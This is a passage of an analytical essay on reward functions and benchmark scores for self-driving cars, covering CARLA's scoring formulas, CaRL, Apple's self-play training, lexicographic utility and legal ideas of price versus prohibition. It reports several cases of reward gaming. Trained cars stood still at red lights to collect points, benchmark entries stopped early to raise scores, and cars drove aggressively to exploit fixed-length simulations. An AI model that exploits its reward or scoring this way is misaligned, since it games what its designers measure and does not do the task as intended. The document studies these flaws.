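The Tartu reward also scores a trip that ends in a crash higher than staying parked, at least if its rewards are added up without discounting. A 10 km trip at 50 km/h passes about 144 waypoints, worth 36 points. A crash halfway leaves the car with 18 points for waypoints minus 2.4 for the collision, or 15.6, compared with 0 for staying parked. However, the training episodes last only 20 to 40 seconds, and a crash that early has a negative total. Finishing the trip safely also scores higher than crashing, so the reward still discourages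 collisions. The comparison with staying parked matters when a car cannot yet drive safely.

### Why developers keep the penalties low

Knox and colleagues acknowledge a practical objection to large crash penalties. A system crashes often early in its training. If the penalty is large enough, standing still earns more reward than the system's current driving, so it may stop moving and never gain the experience it needs to improve.

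They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. The final penalty would then represent the risk that people accept, while the smaller ones would only help the system learn. Papers often don't make this distinction. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the system drove satisfactorily. Weights chosen this way reflect what helped a particular algorithm learn, which may have little to do with how bad its designers think a collision is.

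The same problem affects rewards for good habits. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function included a reward for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money so that designers would not have to invent weights. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone would cost $11.60. Such figures would give the weights a public source, but Knox and colleagues concede, when discussing how to score obedience to the law, that fines, lost time and prison sentences are harder to convert.

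### The CARLA driving score

A benchmark score does not train a car directly, but it determines which systems researchers regard as better. CARLA's public leaderboard ranks systems by a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* give the same formula for this factor:

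$$P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and each one multiplies the score by $p_j$. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the product with a sum in the denominator:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

| Infraction | Factor $p_j$ in 1.0 and 2.0 | Coefficient $c_j$ in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
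| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Under the old formula, running two red lights gave a factor of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, slightly lower than the 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. If two systems completed the same share of the route, one that ran two red lights on empty roads therefore ranked below one that hit a pedestrian.

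The new formula reverses this order, since running two red lights now gives a factor of 1/1.8, or 0.56, and hitting one pedestrian still gives 0.50. But running three red lights gives 0.45, and running four stop signs gives the same factor as hitting one pedestrian. Different coefficients would change how many of these violations it takes to match or outweigh hitting a pedestrian, but some number still would. A ranked score could treat injuring one person as worse than running any number of stop signs.

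The new formula also deducts a smaller share of the remaining score for each additional pedestrian hit. The old formula halved the remaining score every time. The new one halves it for the first pedestrian, deducts a third of what is left for the second, and deducts an eleventh for the tenth.

Neither version distinguishes a light bump from a fatal impact, and neither has a coefficient for crossing a solid line or passing someone too closely. But version 2.1 penalizes a car that is blocked in a scenario for more than four minutes as heavily as one that runs a red light, with a penalty of 0.4. It also applies a penalty of up to 0.4 for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic, and can do so after each quarter of the route.

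### How stopping early raised the score

CARLA introduced the new formula in March 2025 because participants had found they could score higher by not finishing the route. The leaderboard ends a route if the car does nothing for 180 seconds of simulated time, and it keeps the score earned so far. Participants could therefore avoid penalties for further infractions by having the car stop.

CARLA does not publish a worked example, but its formulas are enough to construct one. Suppose a car runs four red lights over a full route, and treat these infractions as building up evenly. After a fraction $x$ of the route, the old score is:

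$$S_{\text{old}}(x) = 100x \times 0.7^{4x}$$

The derivative is zero at $x = -1/(4\ln 0.7)$, or about 0.70. Beyond that point, each further kilometre loses more in expected penalties than it adds in progress. The new score is $100x/(1+1.6x)$, which keeps rising to the end.

| Share of route completed | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| 50% | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| 70% | 25.8 | 33.0 |
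| 100% | 24.0 | 38.5 |

The new formula therefore removes the reason to stop, even for dangerous cars. If a car commits infractions at a steady rate, with coefficients that add up to $k$ over the full route, its score after a fraction $x$ of the route is $100x/(1+kx)$. This always increases with $x$, however large $k$ is. For example, a car that would hit ten pedestrians at a steady rate over the full route scores 8.3 if it stops halfway, after hitting five, and 9.1 if it finishes.

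When infractions come one at a time, a car can sometimes score higher by stopping early than by driving on. Suppose a car has completed 80% of the route without an infraction and correctly predicts that it will run one red light before the end. It scores 80 if it stops and 100/1.4, or about 71, if it continues. CARLA's claim that early stopping no longer works is therefore too strong, although a car would need to predict its own infractions well to benefit from stopping.

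### Scores that a collision reduces to zero

Other benchmarks treat collisions more severely. NAVSIM, which scores planned trajectories on short recorded scenes, multiplies the score for a scene by zero if the car causes a collision. The related benchmark nuPlan uses the same principle in simulations of 15 seconds. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, give its formula:

$$\text{score} = \prod_m s_m \times \frac{\sum_w a_w s_w}{\sum_w a_w}$$

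The first part of the score is a product that can reduce the whole score to zero if the car is at fault in a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or fails to make progress. The second part is a weighted average of time to collision, progress along the route, compliance with the speed limit and comfort, with weights $a_w$ of 5, 5, 4 and 2.

Within one scene, comfort and progress cannot compensate for a collision that sets the product to zero. But the final result is an average over all scenes, so comfort and progress in other scenes can offset that collision. Comfort accounts for 2/16 of a scene's score, or 12.5 of 100 points. A planner that drives perfectly except for an uncomfortable ride in eight scenes therefore gets the same result as one that drives perfectly except for one such collision. A scene's score also cannot fall below zero, so hitting five people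 scores the same as hitting one.

The scores also depend on what the benchmarks count as an infraction. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuPlan doesn't penalize running a red light, while CARLA penalizes it nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. Running a red light can even raise the nuPlan score, since the car makes progress and avoids the discomfort of braking hard. The benchmarks also treat fault differently. When another vehicle hits the tested car from behind, CARLA counts the collision against the tested car, even if the other vehicle has just run a red light.

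### A simpler reward for large-scale training

Jaeger and colleagues wanted to avoid rewards that add up many terms. They studied a popular reward of this kind, from an earlier system called Roach, which gives a car points for being close to a desired speed, position and direction. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects points at every step. Some trained cars learned to stay put when the light turned green, because they could collect more points once it turned red again.

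*CaRL* replaces these terms with a reward for progress:

$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \prod p_t - T$$

$\text{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. A route has only 100 points, so a car cannot earn an unlimited number by waiting. The factors $p_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward for progress while the car drives badly. For example, the speeding factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. A car doing 54 km/h in a 50 km/h zone earns half the points per metre, so it earns points at the same rate as a car doing 27 km/h.

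Colliding, running a red light, missing a stop sign or leaving the road ends the drive, so the car loses the progress it could still have made. Colliding or running a red light also incurs a final penalty $T$ of 1 point. Jaeger and colleagues keep $T$ small so that the car does not, early in training, learn to avoid driving, a problem Knox and colleagues describe.

In the street scene, a car neither gains nor loses points while it is in the oncoming lane, so by crossing the line it misses only the progress points for that stretch. Waiting can lower the score more, because the drive also ends if the car has not moved for 90 seconds. Hitting the pedestrian would lower the score by just 1 point more than waiting too long at the same place.

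This reward also fails the test of comparing a crash halfway with staying parked, because the car that crashes keeps up to 50 − 1 = 49 points and the parked car earns none. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that a perfect learner would be safe, because a complete drive without infractions gets the highest possible score under both their reward and CARLA's. But no system drives perfectly, and the two scores may rank flawed drives differently.

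The simple reward worked well for training. The main experiment varied the size of the mini-batch, the amount of experience the algorithm uses for each update. With 256 samples, the Roach reward produced a driving score of 34 and the simple reward 21. With 1,024 samples, the score with the simple reward rose to 38, while the score with the Roach reward fell to 2 because the car often stood still and collected points for position and direction. Larger mini-batches make it easier to train on many computers at once, so Jaeger and colleagues increased the training from 10 million samples to 300 million, and the score rose from 31 to 64.

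CaRL scored far higher than the 22 measured for Roach in its original form, but lower than a planner with hand-written rules, which scored 73. On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 when the other vehicles replayed recorded traffic and 90.6 when they reacted to the car.

The reward also had a gap in nuPlan, where simulations always last 15 seconds and a car that finished its route early had no more points to gain or lose. The trained cars therefore drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues added a small bonus for every moment the car kept driving without a major infraction. In a separate version, they added the terms for speed, comfort and time to collision to the progress term instead of multiplying them, using nuPlan's weights. With twice as much training, this version scored 93.9 and 93.1. They do not recommend it in general, because a car trained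 with a similar reward in early CARLA tests learned not to drive.

### Apple's self-play training

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple instead trained one policy under many sets of reward weights. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 1.6 billion km of self-play in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Each simulated driver was rewarded for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to its lane, and penalised for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh movements. As in the later Tartu experiment, the weights were set randomly for each driver. Some drivers learned to be cautious, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic.

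The trained policy drove more than 3 million km in simulation between incidents, which Sisask and colleagues describe as collisions or leaving the road. It also outperformed systems built specifically for CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without having trained on any of those simulators. In Waymax, which is based on Waymo's recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed most of the others to unavoidable behaviour by the simulated traffic or to scenes that began with a collision already under way.

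These results show that self-play can teach a car to avoid collisions without examples of human driving. The figure of 3 million km is weaker evidence about traffic violations, since a car can run a red light without causing the kind of incident used to calculate it. Although the weights are random in training, developers must still choose one set before the policy drives anywhere, and that set fixes how the policy trades one objective against another.

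How well a policy drives depends on the traffic around it as well as on its reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies with a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, and with another that added comfort and lane-keeping. Policies trained with either reward rarely collided with copies of themselves, but they did not cope well with simulated traffic that behaved differently. According to the paper, Gigaflow's random reward weights solve much of this problem, but developers then have to search for the right range of weights instead of the right weights.

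Designers still combine a reward for progress with penalties and a separate rule for crashes. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in segments of 3.2 seconds. It multiplies progress by factors for speed, comfort, time to collision and position on the road. None of these factors can fall to zero, so bad driving reduces the reward for progress without making it negative. If the car collides with anything or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the whole segment scores −5, whether the car scraped a bumper, put a wheel on the grass or killed a pedestrian.

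## What is lost when driving norms become one number

Suppose a developer sets a penalty of 1 for each minute of delay, 5 for each traffic violation, 50 for each endangerment and 1,000 for each serious harm, and the car in the street scene picks the option with the lowest total. The figures are invented, but few people would dispute how they rank the four concerns.

| Case | Delay | Violations | Endangerments | Serious harms | Total |
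|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: waits for $t$ minutes | $t$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $t$ |
| L: crosses the line on an empty road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| E: crosses and makes an oncoming car brake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 55 |
| P: squeezes past the pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| H: hits the pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,050 |

The table counts one violation in E, although the car breaks two rules with one manoeuvre. The Tartu reward gave L and E the same score, whereas these costs distinguish L, E, P and H. Problems arise when a drive combines several wrongs, when delays grow long and when outcomes are uncertain.

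### What a total of 50 leaves out

A drive with a total of 50 may have involved one endangered pedestrian, ten line crossings on empty roads or fifty minutes of waiting. If delay is counted in whole minutes, twelve combinations of these events add up to 50. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell which combination happened, and a learning algorithm that receives only the total treats them all alike.

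Developers can log the separate counts next to the total, which is enough for an accident investigator. But if the policy learned from totals alone, the log does not help explain why the car acted as it did. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that such a system can report only the situation it perceived and that its action had the highest score. A system that keeps its objectives separate can report what it gave up on one objective to gain on another.

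Separate counts also make it easier to change the penalties later. Suppose a regulator sets the penalty for endangerment at 100. The drive with ten line crossings still totals 50 and the one with the endangered pedestrian now totals 100, but nobody can calculate these new totals from the old ones. A system that has learned to predict only totals must learn again. One that predicts delay, violations, danger and harm separately can apply the new penalties to its existing predictions, which Vamplew and colleagues consider a main advantage of keeping objectives separate.

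### The price of a minute

If oncoming traffic never clears and the van's driver comes back after 56 minutes, the penalty for waiting is 56 and the penalty for E is 55, so the car pulls out and forces an oncoming driver to brake hard. A car that can predict the wait will pull out in the first minute, because waiting first would only add to the total penalty.

Few cars spend an hour behind a van, but delay adds up faster if the developer counts every vehicle in the queue. With eight vehicles waiting, a seven-minute delay adds 56 to the total. Across a fleet, a software update that saves one minute on each of a million trips lowers the total by a million, so it would count as an improvement even if it also caused 950 injuries like the one in H.

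Raising a penalty moves these break-even points but doesn't remove them. If the penalty for endangerment is 500, the car waits up to 505 minutes, or about 63 minutes with eight vehicles in the queue. Multiplying all four penalties by ten changes nothing, because every comparison has the same result. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make the general point that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it stands for. In this example, the ratios between the penalties fix those preferences: one endangerment is as bad as ten violations or fifty minutes.

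Supporters of a single number can reply that every way of driving implies such ratios. A developer who refuses to state how much weight it gives to danger still releases a car that passes pedestrians at some distance and speed, and an observer could estimate the weight from that. A regulator can at least object to a published weight. This is a good argument for publishing the ratios, but it assumes that a sensible specification has a ratio for every pair of concerns.

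### From "forbidden" to "expensive"

The general duty in the German traffic regulations forbids endangering others and makes no exception for delay. Under the costs above, endangering others is only penalized, so a vehicle would do it to avoid a long enough delay. On most days, delays are shorter than that and the two versions lead to the same driving.

A single number also ranks options that have no clear ranking. Suppose the road has no centre line, so that forcing an oncoming car to brake carries a penalty of 50, the same as squeezing past the pedestrian. If the car has to choose between them, a saving of one second, worth 1/60, decides who is put in danger. A developer can accept this if they think the two dangers are exactly equal, since any small advantage may break a tie, but not if they think the dangers have no common scale, because a second of travel time is then irrelevant to the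 choice.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same distinction with fruit. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana is different from having no view on how they compare. A sum of costs can express only the first. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who writes a goal as a reward function assumes that all outcomes are comparable on one scale.

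### The argument in steps

These examples might show only that the developer chose bad costs. The claim that no choice of costs would do needs an argument:

1. A driving specification has to rank policies, and a policy leads to different outcomes with different probabilities.
2. Some driving norms have strict priority, so that no saving in time makes up for any added chance of seriously harming someone.
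3. Whoever maximises the expected sum of a scalar reward accepts a break-even chance of harm for every saving in time.
4. A strict priority has no break-even chance.
5. Therefore no scalar reward can express those norms.

P and H differ only by chance, so they already support the opening premise. The premise about break-even chances comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It places four conditions, or axioms, on how someone ranks lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 99% chance of P and a 1% chance of H.

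- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. If waiting is better than squeezing past, a coin toss between waiting and crossing the line is better than a coin toss between squeezing past and crossing the line.
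- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the higher-ranked lottery always has the higher expected utility. These numbers are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

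The continuity axiom implies that a small enough risk of harm is worth taking for a lesser benefit. Let A be arriving on time, B arriving a minute late and C seriously injuring someone on the way. There must then be a probability $p$ at which risking C for the chance of A is exactly as good as B. With the penalties above, and leaving aside the separate one for endangerment, $1{,}000\,p = 1$. The car would therefore accept any chance of serious injury below one in a thousand to save one minute.

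### Ranking without continuity

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 how to represent a ranking without assuming continuity. According to his theorem, as restated in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), a ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if it can be represented by expected utilities that are lists of numbers, or vectors, compared in lexicographic order. The first entry decides unless it is tied, in which case the second decides, and so on. Continuity holds when the list has only one entry.

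For the street scene, the entries could be serious harms, endangerments, violations and minutes of delay, with lower numbers better. Waiting 56 minutes is then (0, 0, 0, 56) and E is (0, 1, 1, 0). They first differ in the second entry, where waiting has the lower number, so waiting ranks higher and would still do so if it lasted a week. Ranked lists thus restore the difference between "forbidden" and "expensive", but they still don't allow two options to be "not comparable", because completeness still holds. Bowling and colleagues point out that the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without completeness.

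Hausner's theorem does not say how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues give a simple condition under which two are enough, an axiom they call Safety First. It singles out one unsafe outcome, $o^\dagger$, such as killing someone. For any two lotteries $p$ and $q$ that contain only safe outcomes, and any probability $\varepsilon$ above zero, it requires:

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \prec q$$

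The symbol $\prec$ means "is worse than". Any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe one, however good its other outcomes are. We can see why this violates continuity by letting $p$ be arriving on time and $q$ be arriving 56 minutes late, and varying the chance of serious injury on the faster drive.

| Chance of serious injury | Summed cost of the faster drive | Better under summed costs | Better under Safety First |
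|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Faster drive | Faster drive |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | Faster drive | Waiting |
| 1% | 10 | Faster drive | Waiting |
| 5.6% | 56 | Equal | Waiting |
| 10% | 100 | Waiting | Waiting |

When penalties are added together, the faster drive gradually loses its advantage as the chance rises, and the two options are equally good at 5.6%. Under Safety First, waiting becomes better as soon as the chance rises above zero. Safety First therefore violates continuity, which requires some chance at which the two options are equally good.

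Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under Safety First and continuity for the safe outcomes, the ranking orders lotteries by their chance of staying safe, and other differences matter only when these chances are equal.

Giving up continuity need not be irrational. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a common defence of the axioms, that people who violate them make patently bad choices in some multi-stage decisions. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for each swap and end up with the option they started with. Ranked lists avoid this danger because their order contains no such cycles.

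### A large enough weight

If outcomes are certain and finite in number, a large enough weight has the same effect as a strict priority. Suppose a trip can involve at most 120 minutes of delay, 20 violations and 5 endangerments, and each minute of delay has a weight of 1. A violation with a weight of 121 outweighs any possible delay. An endangerment must outweigh the maximum delay and violations combined, which total 120 + 20 × 121 = 2,540, so its weight can be 2,541. A serious harm must likewise outweigh 2,540 + 5 × 2,541 = 15,245, so its weight can be 15,246.

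These costs reproduce the lexicographic order exactly. They also preserve the record, because each total has only one possible breakdown. A total of 2,672, for example, can only come from one endangerment, one violation and ten minutes of delay.

Researchers use milder versions of this method. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), on training AI systems to search for information, adds a bonus for finding useful sources to the score for the final answer. The score and the bonus each run from 0 to 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one. But the bonus can change the ranking when answers have closer scores. An answer that scores 0.6 and gets the full bonus totals 0.85, which beats an answer that scores 0.8 and gets no bonus.

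Even a large penalty for serious harm doesn't stop the car from accepting a small chance of it to save time. If serious harm has a penalty of 15,246 and each minute of delay has a penalty of 1, the car will accept any chance of serious harm below one in 15,246 to save a minute, and almost one in 127 to save two hours. Averaging also hides which outcomes were possible and how likely each was. An expected penalty of 2,541 could mean a certain endangerment or a one-in-six chance of serious harm.

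However high the engineer sets the weight on harm, saving a minute will still outweigh some small enough increase in the chance of harm. A car can pass a pedestrian at 80 centimetres, or 81, or anything in between, and each position changes that chance a little. If the car had only a few policies to choose from and the developer knew the chance of harm for each, some weight would be large enough to make even the smallest difference in harm outweigh the time saved. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

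Very large weights also make minor concerns almost impossible to measure. Suppose serious harm counts as much as a billion minutes of delay and happens on one trip in a million. The total then varies so much from trip to trip that a developer would have to simulate about a trillion trips to estimate the average to within about one minute of delay. Knox and colleagues also worry that large penalties teach a car to stand still.

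Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if any scalar reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several objectives, then a weighted sum of those objectives does too. No weighted sum reproduces a lexicographic order, so no other scalar reward can either, except in degenerate cases, such as when the objectives always agree or always oppose each other.

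Skalse and Abate concede that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy the best one. A developer who knew the ideal way to drive could therefore write a reward for it, but would hardly need to train the car. Skalse and Abate add that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

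### Is reward enough?

The dispute over large weights is part of a wider one about whether maximising a single reward is enough. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that perception, language, social skills and other abilities of intelligent beings can all arise from maximising a reward. Course slides from McGill University present the paper as a thought experiment about whether reward maximisation could serve as a single framework for the whole field. Vamplew and colleagues confirm that the hypothesis concerns a single number. They quote the defence that such a number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and that a general method will also solve the special cases.

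Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They mention a self-driving car that has to consider travel time, energy and the harm it may do to its occupants, other people, animals and property, and they doubt that a weighted sum captures every reasonable balance between these. Suppose a car can wait ten minutes at no risk, drive on at once with a ten-in-a-million chance of harm, or compromise by waiting six minutes with a six-in-a-million chance. No weights make the compromise the best choice. If the penalty is $a$ for each minute and $b$ for each one-in-a-million chance of harm, the compromise has a total penalty of $6a + 6b$, while the smaller of the other two totals is at most $5a + 5b$.

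Tossing a coin between the two extremes gives an average delay of five minutes and an average risk of five in a million, both better than the compromise. A supporter of scalar rewards can fairly make this argument if only averages matter, but on each trip somebody faces either the full delay or the full risk.

The claim about risk also needs qualifying. Skalse and Abate give the example of a person who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. They show that no reward that depends only on the current state and action is equivalent to any of the standard formulas for such caution, at least if the reward has to work for every possible trajectory.

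Bowling and colleagues show that such step-by-step rewards can express exactly the preferences that satisfy the four axioms and a fifth about time. Without discounting, the fifth axiom requires that if two drives are equally likely, it makes no difference which of them gets an extra event at the start. A specification that punishes a second violation more heavily than the first breaks this axiom, because two violations on one drive are then worse than one violation on each of two drives.

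Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found limits of this kind in very simple worlds. In their example, a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. In a driving version, a car must be predictable at two narrow places, so it should either give way at both or go first at both. Let the penalties for giving way be $y_1$ and $y_2$, and those for going first be $g_1$ and $g_2$. The two consistent policies have total penalties of $y_1+y_2$ and $g_1+g_2$, and the two inconsistent ones have $y_1+g_2$ and $g_1+y_2$. Each pair of totals adds up to the same amount, so the consistent policies cannot both have lower penalties than the inconsistent ones.

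Developers can get round this limit by including the car's past actions in the state. If the state records what the car did at the first narrow place, the reward can penalise doing something different at the second. This also works for repeated violations, but not for strict priority, because however much the state contains, there is still a break-even chance of harm, below which the car will accept the risk in exchange for a lower-priority gain.

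Endangerment is also hard to express as a reward because it depends on what could have happened. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and one of their examples is an instruction never to enter a state from which an unsafe state is quickly reachable. An ordinary reward can replace such an instruction in any one environment, but they prove that no single reward can do so in every environment, unless the instruction doesn't really depend on what is possible. For example, a penalty for passing within a metre of a pedestrian may capture the danger in P on an ordinary afternoon but would be too lenient outside a beer tent, where people sway further. Abel and colleagues similarly prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all.

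Apple's self-play policy is evidence that maximising a reward can produce skilled behaviour. But a specification has to state which driving is acceptable, and a single number that is enough for learning to drive may not be enough for that.

### The parked car

The premise that driving norms have strict priority is easier to dispute than the mathematics. Every trip carries some risk of death, which a parked car avoids. At the American rate that Koopman and Widen cite, a ten-kilometre trip has about a one-in-12-million chance of involving a death. Under the Safety First axiom, even that risk makes staying parked better than any trip, however important.

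*Value and unacceptable risk* (2005) considers an everyday form of this objection. People regularly accept a small chance of catastrophe for a small gain, as when they cross a busy street to look for a bargain or drive without a seat belt. The paper replies that if people can also reasonably refuse such risks, rationality does not require continuity. This reply defends a cautious person against the charge of irrationality, but a manufacturer needs a specification under which the car will drive.

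Another reply is that staying parked also carries risk. The passenger may walk, cycle or take an ordinary car instead, and if the autonomous vehicle is safer than these, a strict order favours the trip. But the car would still drive very slowly, because on a clear road 20 km/h is usually a little safer for pedestrians than 30, and 10 a little safer than 20. Delay would matter only when two options had exactly the same chance of harm, which almost never happens when the chances are estimates. The lower entries in a ranked list would therefore hardly ever have any effect, which may be why the forum post *VNM expected utility theory* calls continuity the theory's biggest shortcoming and yet not very limiting in practice.

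A third possibility is to apply the priority only to serious dangers and allow trade-offs among minor ones. *Continuity and catastrophic risk* (2022) shows that this is difficult for someone who wants to maximise a continuous quantity such as lifetime income. If they accept transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, they cannot consistently accept continuity in easy cases and reject it for catastrophes.

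Suppose a minute of delay is as bad as a 1% chance of a bruise, a bruise is as bad as a 1% chance of a broken wrist, and a broken wrist is as bad as a 1% chance of death. The independence axiom lets us replace each injury with its equivalent, so a minute of delay is as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of death. Anyone who rejects that result but keeps the other axioms has to reject one of the steps. German law puts human life above all other interests, which suggests rejecting the last step. A developer would then have to defend the claim that any chance of death, however small, is worse than a broken wrist.

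The priority of safety is more plausible if it applies only above a certain level of risk. A car could treat a one-in-12-million chance of death as part of ordinary driving, and refuse a 1% chance of injuring a pedestrian whatever the delay. This weaker norm lets the car drive, but it still can't be written as an ordinary sum of costs. Skalse and Abate show that a goal of this form, which requires one quantity to reach a threshold before another counts, has no equivalent scalar reward except in trivial cases. The developer must still set the threshold and decide whether it applies to each manoeuvre, each trip or the whole fleet. The scope matters because 12 million trips, each with a one-in-12-million chance of death, add up to one expected death.

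## Price or prohibition: putting hard limits on driving behaviour

With a penalty of 5 for a traffic violation and 1 for each minute of delay, the car behind the van crosses the solid line whenever the predicted wait exceeds five minutes. The penalty works like a toll, whereas German law treats the same crossing as an offence, even if the fine is no larger than some tolls. A developer who wants to keep that distinction can replace the penalty with a hard limit, which no gain elsewhere can outweigh.

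### Tolls and fines

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the American legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay to do something the law permits, from a sanction, which the law imposes on people who do what it forbids. A driver who puts money in a parking meter has paid a price and done nothing wrong, while a driver ticketed for blocking a fire hydrant has broken a rule and still has to move the car.

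The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had made a similar point in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A fine and a tax can take the same sum from a person, but only the fine is for breaking a rule meant to guide conduct. Hart admitted that if inflation makes a fine so small that people pay it cheerfully, they come to regard it as a tax and break the rule often.

Prices and sanctions also affect behaviour differently. Suppose driving $x$ km/h over the limit is worth $10x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ euros to a driver in a hurry. The benefit peaks at 50 euros, when the driver is 10 km/h over.

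| Charge | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| None | 10 km/h over |
| 4 euros per km/h over | 6 km/h over |
| 5 euros per km/h over | 5 km/h over |
| 40 euros for any speeding | 10 km/h over |
| 60 euros for any speeding | Keeps to the limit |
| 80 euros for any speeding | Keeps to the limit |

A small change in the price changes the driver's speed a little. The flat fine affects the driver's speed only once it exceeds 50 euros, and raising it further makes no difference. Cooter concluded that prices suit activities whose harm officials can measure, and sanctions suit cases where officials know what people should do but not exactly how much harm a breach causes. A toll is therefore suitable for using a crowded road, and a sanction for running a red light.

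All this assumes that the police catch every speeder. If they catch one in twenty, even a fine of 600 euros has an expected cost of only 30 euros, and the driver goes back to doing 10 km/h over the limit. A driver who multiplies the fine by the chance of paying it is treating the sanction as a price. A planner that minimises expected cost treats every penalty its developers give it the same way.

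### Late parents in Haifa

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. For the first four weeks they only counted the late arrivals. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about three dollars, for parents who came at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

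Lateness at the six centres rose over the following weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, lateness stayed high. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt they were imposing on the teachers, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Parents may also have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them.

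The experiment covers one small fine at ten centres, so it does not show that fines generally backfire. A fine of 500 shekels would probably have made parents arrive on time. The result also depends on the parents' feeling of obligation, which a planner does not have. If developers removed a penalty from a planner, it would immediately return to its earlier behaviour. The people who run a robotaxi company are more like the parents, because they can come to see a fine as a running cost.

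### Tesla's rolling stops

The test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which required the driver to keep watching the road, once included a setting that let cars roll through stop signs. According to Tesla's recall report of early 2022, a car using it could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second), 25 times the highest speed that counts as standing still in Maierhofer and colleagues' formula. The software allowed this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was sufficient and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

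These conditions make a rolling stop resemble case L, a violation that endangers nobody the car can detect. Many human drivers also make rolling stops, and a driver who used the setting risked only an occasional ticket. The rule therefore had a price under this setting, but the regulator, NHTSA, did not treat it that way. After two meetings with the agency, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update, although the company knew of no crash or injury the function had caused.

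The agency had reason to be stricter with software than the police are with people, because Tesla had decided in advance that tens of thousands of cars could roll through stop signs, while a driver who does so makes one decision at one junction. The conditions Tesla set also depended on what the cameras could detect, and they would not detect a child behind a hedge. Regulators have not applied this reasoning everywhere, since ordinary cruise control still lets drivers set a speed above the posted limit.

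### What San Francisco charges for parking

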